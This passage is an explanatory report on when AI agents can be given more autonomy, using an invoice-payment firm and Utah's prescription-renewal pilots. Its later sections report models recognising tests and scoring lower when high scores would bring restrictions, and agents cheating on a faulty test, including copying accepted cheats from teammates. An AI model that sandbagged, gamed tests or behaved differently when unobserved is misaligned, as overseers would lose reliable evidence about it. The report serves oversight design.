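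Some uncertainty will remain, and both pairs of researchers favour admitting it. Littlewood and Strigini suggest accepting less strict requirements early in a system's life and openly treating this as a decision about acceptable risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that include scheduled reviews and change as evidence arrives. For the invoice firm, a pilot might mean a low daily cap.

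### Tasks with many steps

Garman's warning about long tasks, made at the launch of AWS Greenlight, rests on the fact that if each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. Even over 20 steps, its chance of success is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To finish nine in ten such tasks, it would need to get 99.5 per cent of steps right.

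Steps are rarely independent, though, and the same 95 per cent success rate per step can produce very different results. At one extreme, an agent doing 20-step tasks gets every step wrong in 5 per cent of tasks and every step right in the rest, so it completes 95 per cent of them. At the other, it makes exactly one mistake in each task and completes none.

When errors cascade from one step to the next, they are concentrated in fewer tasks, so for a given error rate per step the success rate is higher than 36 per cent. Alenezi, however, describes 36 per cent as an upper bound because of cascades. Cascades do increase the damage within a failed task, since an agent that misreads a supplier's name at step 2 may spend 18 more steps acting on it. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which the formula does not account for.

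The practical answer is to test whole tasks. The rule of three works just as well when each case is a complete 20-step task, and the firm then doesn't have to assume anything about how the steps are related. The tasks must still be independent of one another.

### Measures of reliability

An error rate leaves out much of what an organisation needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures.

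| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost the same | Low for outcomes; agents choose similar actions but vary the order |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the request | Mostly high for failures and formats; rewording still causes trouble for many models |
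| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures, plus a score combining the two | Confidence now matches success rates better, but is not reliably higher for successes |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | Newer models break fewer rules; severe violations are rare |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests, including refunds and changes to bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability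 gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The consistency measure can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². Suppose two agents both succeed in 60 per cent of runs. One always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, so it scores 1. The other has a 60 per cent chance on every task and scores 0.04. An organisation could work with the first agent by sending those four kinds of task to a person, but it would not know which tasks to send if it used the second.

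Confidence scores matter for the same reason, since a system can use them to choose which cases to refer to a person. If an agent is 90 per cent confident about every case and right 90 per cent of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they cannot help it choose which cases to refer because they are all the same.

These results are limited because Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup for each set of tasks and a language model to judge safety, and developers have since released stronger models. They also had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answers in the answer key. The remaining 26 are too few to show much about rare failures. By the same calculation as before, an agent that handled all 26 perfectly could still fail on about 11 per cent of similar tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model,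 which is relevant to organisations that want an agent to pay invoices.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, and that they require more reliability as autonomy increases. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

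They do not specify how much the requirements should rise, but the increase can be calculated for the invoice example. Suppose the firm can tolerate wrong payments on 1 per cent of invoices. While a clerk approves each payment and catches 60 per cent of errors, the system can err on 2.5 per cent of invoices, because only 40 per cent of its errors get through. Once the clerk stops approving payments, the system can err on only 1 per cent, so the evidence required rises from 120 clean cases to 300.

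Such calculations need a clear definition of failure, a known mix of cases and stable conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI agents in general have none of these, so they offer separate measures instead of a single failure rate. A bounded process such as paying invoices has a clear definition of failure, because each payment is either right or wrong, and a largely known mix of cases, because next month's invoices will mostly resemble this month's. This is a good reason to extend autonomy one process at a time.

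### Switching rules in factories

Manufacturers have for decades adjusted how much they check based on past results. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from each lot of goods and accepts or refuses the whole lot. The method's best-known rules began as an American military standard (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026) and are now an international one (ISO, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, 2026). The international standard applies to each production process separately. It covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods, and the producer and buyer can be two departments of the same company.

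Inspection starts at a normal level and then follows switching rules, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out in a chart.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The buyer refuses 2 lots out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | The buyer accepts 5 lots in a row |
| Tightened to discontinued | The buyer refuses 5 lots during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
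| Reduced to normal | The buyer refuses 1 lot |

According to *Acceptance Sampling*, a guide from the testing-equipment maker Instron, the simplest plans add two points to the switching score for each accepted lot and reset it to zero after a refusal, so reduced inspection takes 15 accepted lots in a row. Production must also be steady, and the authority responsible for inspection must approve. ISO describes tightening as automatic protection for the buyer and relaxation as an incentive that the authority may offer. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule for AI systems has the same asymmetry.

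Under a plan invented here for illustration, the invoice firm could treat each day's payments as a lot, check 50 of them and accept the lot if it finds no more than one error. A single day's check is weak evidence, because a system that starts getting 4 per cent of payments wrong still has a 40 per cent chance of passing. But there is a 91 per cent chance that it fails on at least two of five days, which triggers tightened inspection. Its chance of passing 15 days in a row, which qualifies it for reduced inspection, is about one in a million. For a system with a 0.5 per cent error rate, that chance is about two in three.

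The 2026 edition adds a further step for producers with reliable quality controls. After ten good lots, the buyer can skip inspecting some lots. ISO's final draft of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025) sets the rate at two lots inspected out of every five, chosen at random. The standard therefore requires regular checks on even the most trusted producer, and has no equivalent to the invoice firm's last stage, where people see only the exceptions that the system refers.

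The precedent fits AI systems imperfectly. A factory can send back a bad lot, whereas the firm has already paid its invoices by the time it reviews them. The firm could hold each day's payments until the sample passes, which would delay them slightly. The rules also require a long series of lots from a reasonably stable process. For isolated lots and short series, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), a companion standard, provides separate plans without switching. A firm whose vendor often replaces the model may have several short series instead of one long one. Sampling is also no better at catching ruinous errors here than elsewhere. ISO assigns the most serious faults a very small acceptable rate, and the smaller the rate, the larger the sample needed to verify it.

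### Better than what?

Every threshold depends on what the firm compares the system with. Perfection is the simplest standard, but clerks don't meet it, and no finite record can show that a system does. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients, and it could operate where a surgeon cannot. Insisting on perfection would deny patients those benefits. Perfection makes sense as a standard only for outcomes that the firm can make impossible, such as a payment above the gateway's limit.

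Comparing the system with the average employee seems fairer, but the firm first has to know how often its employees are wrong. Few firms check their clerks' work as closely as they would check an AI system's. Even the extensive records on human drivers have gaps, as Kalra and Paddock note, because drivers leave many crashes unreported. The human benchmark also changed as the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

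Comparisons can also take far more cases than fixed thresholds do. If the firm knows that its clerks get 2 per cent of invoices wrong, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the number of checked invoices needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of success, that the system is better.

| System's true error rate | Improvement on the clerks | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | about 620 |
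| 1.6% | 20% | about 6,200 |
| 1.9% | 5% | about 118,000 |

The firm could use a less demanding test. Kalra and Paddock mention tests of non-inferiority, which aim to show only that a new option is not worse by more than a small, stated margin. If the firm would accept an error rate of up to 2.5 per cent because the system is cheaper, and the true rate is 1.6 per cent, about 1,200 invoices are enough. The margin is a judgement about cost and harm, so somebody should have to defend it. An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered, like a clerk's, or all fall on one supplier.

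A firm considering whether to end prior approval can usually keep the person and the system working together instead. Suppose clerks alone get 2 per cent of invoices wrong and the system alone gets 1 per cent wrong. If a clerk reviews the system's payments and catches 60 per cent of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.4 per cent. Ending approval would then multiply the firm's errors by two and a half, even though the system alone makes half as many errors as clerks alone.

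The firm should compare the system alone with the person and the system together, because that is the arrangement it would be giving up. It should measure their joint error rate directly, since a tired clerk may add much less than 60 per cent. Even if the joint rate is lower, the firm could reasonably stop requiring approval when the system errs on only 1 per cent of invoices, because its reviews then cost more than they save. Errors would rise, so the firm should justify the change by comparing costs, including its suppliers' losses, rather than by noting that the system makes fewer mistakes than a clerk.

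## Why a good record can mislead

The rule of three and the calculations built on it work only if the track record is accurate and the conditions behind it still hold. A record can show no errors because reviewers missed them. An accurate record can also mislead if the system has changed since, behaves differently when nobody is checking, or now works alongside other agents.

### What an approval is worth

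Claude Code normally asks for its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these prompts. (Approval fatigue is partly why Anthropic built the auto mode, in which software judges the riskier actions instead.)

A user can accept most of an agent's requests without being careless. Suppose two agents each make 100 requests. The first makes 7 bad ones, and its user refuses them all. The second makes 10 bad ones, and its user refuses 6 of them and one harmless request. Both users accept 93 requests, but the second user lets 4 bad ones through. If an organisation counts approvals as successes, the two agents have identical track records.

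Many approvals are probably habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt left out information that even a careful user would have needed. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

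An experiment suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately still let through 40 per cent of the overreaching ones. Eighteen prompts are too few to exhaust most people. Some participants may have approved the extra actions because they thought them harmless or helpful, but such approvals are still poor evidence that the agent kept to its task.

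Another group in the experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but let through 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, nearly all by approving them when asked. The groups differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not explain this result. But it counts against the hope that people will examine each request more carefully if they receive fewer.

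### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise a competent system gradually lose the attention and skill they need to supervise it. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of them also wrote the case against fully autonomous agents.

The argument relies partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and her co-authors cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) and by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) indicating that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Prior approval puts the clerk in this position, because the proposed payment is already on the screen. Expertise does not fully prevent the bias, since experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend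 to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests and that an agent will follow its plan.

Relying on an automated system can also weaken its operators' skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that needs a person. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the resulting "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who only monitor a process lose track of its state. More recently, an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies raised concerns about their skill without it.

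The evidence for automation bias is stronger than the evidence that supervising AI agents erodes skill. An observational study cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other changes in a hospital, and some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite about agents is developers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must follow a multi-step plan while the agent carries it out. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

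If developers train a system on its reviewers' approvals, it may get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that answers were correct, but no better at getting the answers right. An invoice system trained this way could write increasingly persuasive explanations for its payments. The clerk's correction rate would then fall, which would count as progress under the promotion rule.

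### Measuring what reviewers miss

The most direct remedy is to test people with planted errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of threats into X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who miss errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

But small tests leave a lot of doubt. If the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, as in the earlier example, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. A measured correction rate of 0.9 per cent would then mean a true error rate between 1.1 and 2.5 per cent, even before allowing for chance in the correction rate. The firm would need about 90 planted errors to know the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a clerk who notices every doubled invoice total may still miss a forged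 letter about new bank details.

A blind second review can find errors that nobody thought to plant. A second clerk processes the same invoices without seeing the system's proposals or the first clerk's decisions, and so cannot simply agree with them. Suppose the first clerk found 9 errors in 1,000 payments, the second finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The first clerk caught half of the errors that the second found. If the first clerk catches half of all errors, the 1,000 payments contain about 18, including 3 that neither clerk found. The error rate is then 1.8 per cent, nearly twice the firm's limit for promotion. It would be higher if some errors are hard for anyone to find.

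The second clerk's work is expensive, so the firm might repeat it only before a promotion. A cheaper option is to have the first clerk record a decision before seeing the system's. Buçinca and her co-authors found that such interventions can reduce overreliance, although people tend to like them less. Rotating staff and having them regularly process invoices without help may preserve their skill.

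*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft that proposes a common way for banks to document what an agent may do and how well it does it. Mike Hsu was formerly the acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator. The draft classifies agents according to the quality of review. At tier T2 of its scale, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the logs show that reviewers approve almost everything quickly, with few edits or refusals, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings are. By this standard, a firm considering whether to end prior approval might already have done so in practice.

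In their draft, Hsu and colleagues leave open when a review is too quick and whether tests with planted errors predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. They also want protections for staff, because a record of how long each clerk spends on each invoice could easily be used to discipline clerks. Staff who expect this may slow down without reading any more carefully, which would make the measure useless.

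### Changes that void a record

Even an accurate record covers only a particular system doing particular work. Hsu and colleagues therefore tie evidence to a *deployment*, which includes the model and its version, the software around it, its tools and access rights, the environment it runs in and the person accountable for it. A model with read-only access and the same model with permission to send payments would be two deployments, each needing its own evidence.

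They write the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the tier of autonomy, O is the setting in which the agent works (including its use, customers and jurisdiction), A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. Evidence that the agent is reliable applies only within this scope.

Each profile has an *invalidation list*, which states in advance which changes void the evidence or require repeating some tests. Changes that ordinarily void the evidence include a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, new access, new ways for agents to delegate work to each other, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. For the invoice firm, the list might look like this.

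| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Void until the firm has tested the new one |
| The system may now issue refunds | Void, because this is a new and riskier kind of action |
| The firm removes the $200,000 daily cap | Void, because the evidence assumed the cap |
| Another agent starts passing it invoices | Void, because work now reaches it by a new route |
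| The firm takes on suppliers abroad | Does not cover the new invoices; the firm tests those separately |
| The firm rewords the system's instructions | Repeat some of the tests |
| The same suppliers send 5 per cent more invoices | None |

The second-last change is the hardest to classify. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request still causes trouble for many models, so almost any edit to the instructions "could" alter behaviour. If the firm read the list strictly, it would have to void the record every time somebody corrected a sentence, but a looser reading would leave the decision to a manager who wants to avoid another trial. Rerunning past invoices after each edit, as the firm could for a new model, would be an easy way to find out which edits matter.

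Hsu and colleagues also give each profile an end date, which guards against changes that nobody at the firm has noticed. In both their worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that examines financial-crime alerts, the evidence lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The invoice firm could renew its evidence that often, since it processes 10,000 invoices a month. A process with only 50 cases a month would not produce enough evidence in that time. Even if every case were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 6 per cent, and the evidence would expire before the firm could collect enough cases to lower it.

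Voiding records also becomes more disruptive when many agents share a platform. BNY has 20,000 employees building agents on one, according to Hsu and colleagues. In their scheme, if the evidence for a platform's controls becomes void, so does the evidence for every agent that depends on them. This is logical because a fault in the platform would affect them all, but it gives a bank a strong incentive to decide that a change to its platform was not material. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions will lean towards favourable classifications, and plan to test their countermeasures in pilots.

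### Behaviour under observation

An organisation normally collects a system's track record while people are checking its work, then uses that record to decide whether they can stop checking. This assumes the system will behave the same way once they stop.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The report warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until a model is in use.

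Later work has measured more carefully how well models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and newer models from each of the main developers did better than older ones. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random example of real use, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time.

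Models that recognise a test do not necessarily behave differently, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they appeared to be under observation and when they did not. The difference exceeded 1 per cent in only five of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which say during a task that they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. Evaluators still take seriously the possibility that models change their behaviour when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

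For a process such as paying invoices, this is probably the least urgent reason to doubt a record. The research covers mostly safety tests and conversations, and nobody has shown that a payment system becomes less careful when its reviewer is absent. But an invoice system could easily distinguish prior approval from autonomy, because under prior approval each payment waits for a clerk. A firm that ends prior approval will therefore run the system under different conditions from those in which it collected its evidence, even if it changes nothing else.

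Later review is less vulnerable to a system that behaves differently when it is checked. If the firm chooses a random sample only after the payments have gone out, the system cannot tell which ones a person will examine, so it cannot treat them differently. The firm could also compare the error rate in its first samples after promotion with the rate under prior approval, and withdraw autonomy if it has risen sharply. Shadow mode gives similar protection if the system receives live invoices in the usual format and nothing in its instructions or tools indicates that its decisions will have no effect.

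### Records earned alone

Organisations increasingly run agents in teams whose members read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one member of such a team cheats. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each before starting.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made it pass, for example by having the program return the wrong answer the test expected.

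When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file containing its teammates' code from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
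| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that agents treated acceptance as permission. They also learned a method from the cheat, which would explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. So catching the first cheat was not enough to prevent copying if it stayed where other agents could see it.

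In the first round, 33 per cent of team members cheated even though the shared file was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. A firm could therefore lead an agent with a good record to cheat by adding an instruction that seems purely administrative.

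In networks of 256 agents that could each see the work of six neighbours, cheating spread from a single planted cheater. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30 per cent of agents were doing it, or 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Over the whole experiment, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The results do not show that every team of agents will cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit also weakened when a fresh agent took over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared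 with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library while working on mathematical proofs. The software automatically added every proof it accepted to the library, including fraudulent ones, which other agents found when they looked there for good technique. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes misbehaviour spreading through a group of agents, but cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear. The agents may have found the bad advice only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

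The invoice firm could have the same problem if it split the work among several agents. Suppose the payment software accepts any invoice that matches its delivery record. One agent finds a mismatch and edits the delivery record, and the payment goes through. Other agents can see in the case notes that this worked. Each of them may have a spotless record from months of working alone, but in those months it never saw another agent cheat successfully.

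To prevent this, Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes checks the agents cannot see, and making sure that an honest agent's warning arrives before acceptance. The second recommendation has fairly strong support, since 20 per cent of agents cheated when the warning came before acceptance, compared with 82 per cent when the same warning came after it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop others from copying it.

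### A stricter promotion rule

Each of these problems calls for an extra condition in the invoice firm's promotion rule, and each condition has a cost.

| Problem | Extra condition | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors | Divide the correction rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | About 90 planted errors before a promotion |
| The system or its work changes | List the changes that void the record, and set an end date | Another trial after each such change |
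| The system may behave differently unobserved | After promotion, keep checking a random sample chosen once the payments have gone out | $1,500 a month for 500 checks |
| The system joins a team | Promote the team as a whole, after a trial in which its shared notes include accepted bad work | A trial for each new combination of agents |

A firm with 10,000 invoices a month could afford all of these extra conditions. A small firm might reasonably conclude that they cost more than the clerk does, and keep requiring prior approval.

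Supporters of earned autonomy can reply that an imperfect record is still better than none, since a firm without one would have to rely on the vendor's test scores or on how much it wants to save. Most of the flaws in these records make a system look better than it is, so a poor record can be enough reason to refuse more autonomy even when a good one is not enough to grant it. For example, if a half-attentive clerk still corrects 4 per cent of payments, the true error rate is probably at least that high, and the firm should not give the system more autonomy.

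Whether a good but flawed record helps a firm depends on what the firm would do without it. Anthropic makes a similar comparison for its auto mode, which it considers a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts altogether, but arguably a step back for people who carefully approve each action. If the invoice firm is going to cut its clerks' hours anyway, even an unreliable record may stop it from trusting a bad system. If it would otherwise have kept a careful clerk, a record of 1,000 payments approved out of habit could lead it to remove a check that was working.

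## Extensions written into rules: prescriptions, diagnosis and driverless cars

An organisation that keeps its own track record also judges whether that record is good enough, and it usually gains by deciding that it is. In some regulated fields, an outside authority decides instead, under conditions published in advance. Utah has published a rule for when an AI system that renews prescriptions can be given more autonomy. The US Food and Drug Administration relied on a single trial for software that diagnoses eye disease, and California issues permits for driverless cars in stages.

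### Prescription renewals in Utah

The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. Deseret News (2026) reported that the programme went live in December 2025.

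KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived the state's requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Utah office can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

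The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025, for 12 months. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it refers the patient to a physician. The list of about 190 eligible drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

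The signed agreement has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The system's renewals need prior approval in phase one. In phase two, all of them are reviewed afterwards, and in phase three only a sample is. In every phase, pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician.

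### Two hundred and fifty of what?

Published accounts of the first threshold conflict. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, while Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the threshold as 250 patients. The signed agreement set it at 250 patients across all drugs, but the Office has since changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group. Medical Economics' account is therefore close to the current rule but does not match the agreement.

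Under the original rule, 250 patients might have included 150 who took cholesterol pills and only three who took a blood thinner, and the system could then have renewed blood thinners without prior approval. The new rule requires 250 reviews for each group of drugs, which is much closer to earning autonomy one process at a time. The signed list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if each class is a group, the system needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before it can work alone on the whole list. Even so, by the rule of three, 250 reviews without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent in that group.

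### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then looked at the case. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

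| What the system did | What physicians concluded | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| Referred the patient | The physician agreed with the referral | 193 |
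| Referred the patient | The physician thought the system too cautious | 87 |

At least one physician therefore supported 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. This figure is biased upwards because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted, they would probably have questioned some.

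The second physician overruled the first in about two thirds of the disputed cases, so physicians disagree among themselves. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's Medical Licensing Board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That puts the system within the normal range of medical opinion, at least on the cases it has handled. But physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewers could all wrongly approve the renewal.

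The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Office stated in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic rated the disagreements so far as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the Office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

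### Why the company's earlier figure was higher

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its system with physicians on 500 urgent-care video visits and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between 99.2 and 91 per cent does not show that the system got worse.

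The earlier study covered people with a new complaint, such as a cough or a rash, whereas the pilot covers people who already take a drug for a chronic condition. Treatment plans can also match when the diagnoses differ, since rest and fluids suit several illnesses. The system and the physician gave the same leading diagnosis in only 81 per cent of the 500 cases, so many of the matching plans must have followed different diagnoses. A renewal, by contrast, is a single decision about one drug, and a physician who wants a recent kidney test before approving it counts as disagreeing.

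The denominators differ too. The 91 per cent excludes patients whom the system referred. With them included, physicians agreed with the system's decision in about 85 per cent of cases, endorsing 655 renewals and 193 referrals per 1,000 requests. Most of the additional disagreement comes from the system being too cautious, which means the patient has a video visit they didn't need. Neither study measured the share of recommended renewals that would have harmed someone, which is the most useful number for a decision about autonomy.

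The 99.2 per cent figure was therefore weak evidence for letting the system renew prescriptions on its own, but a reasonable basis for starting a trial in which physicians approved every renewal.

### A count without a pass mark

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including the share of requests the system approves and how often physicians agree with it. It sets no threshold for any of these measures, though Utah's later pilots are more exact. Moving to phase two requires the Office's approval, so 250 is the minimum amount of evidence, and officials judge whether the results are good enough.

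| Pilot | Task | Prior approval | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | One physician, with a second for disputed cases | 250 prescriptions in a medication group and the Office's approval; no agreement rate in the signed text |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | One physician, for the first 250 requests | More than 98% agreement, then more than 99% over the next 1,000 requests |
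| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat mild acne | Two independent physicians | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops" |

The Legion figures come from a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If both pilots define agreement in the same way, Doctronic would not have advanced by that standard, whether its score was 91 or 97 per cent.

Nolla's rule requires the lowest agreement rate of the three, even though the system starts new treatments. But it adds a condition on the severity of errors, which agreement rates don't measure. The system can't be promoted if it misses even one hard stop, a fact such as pregnancy that must always end the automated process. The rules for Nolla's type of pilot also withdraw autonomy automatically after a severe adverse event. The company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to physician approval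 of every case.

### The physicians' objections

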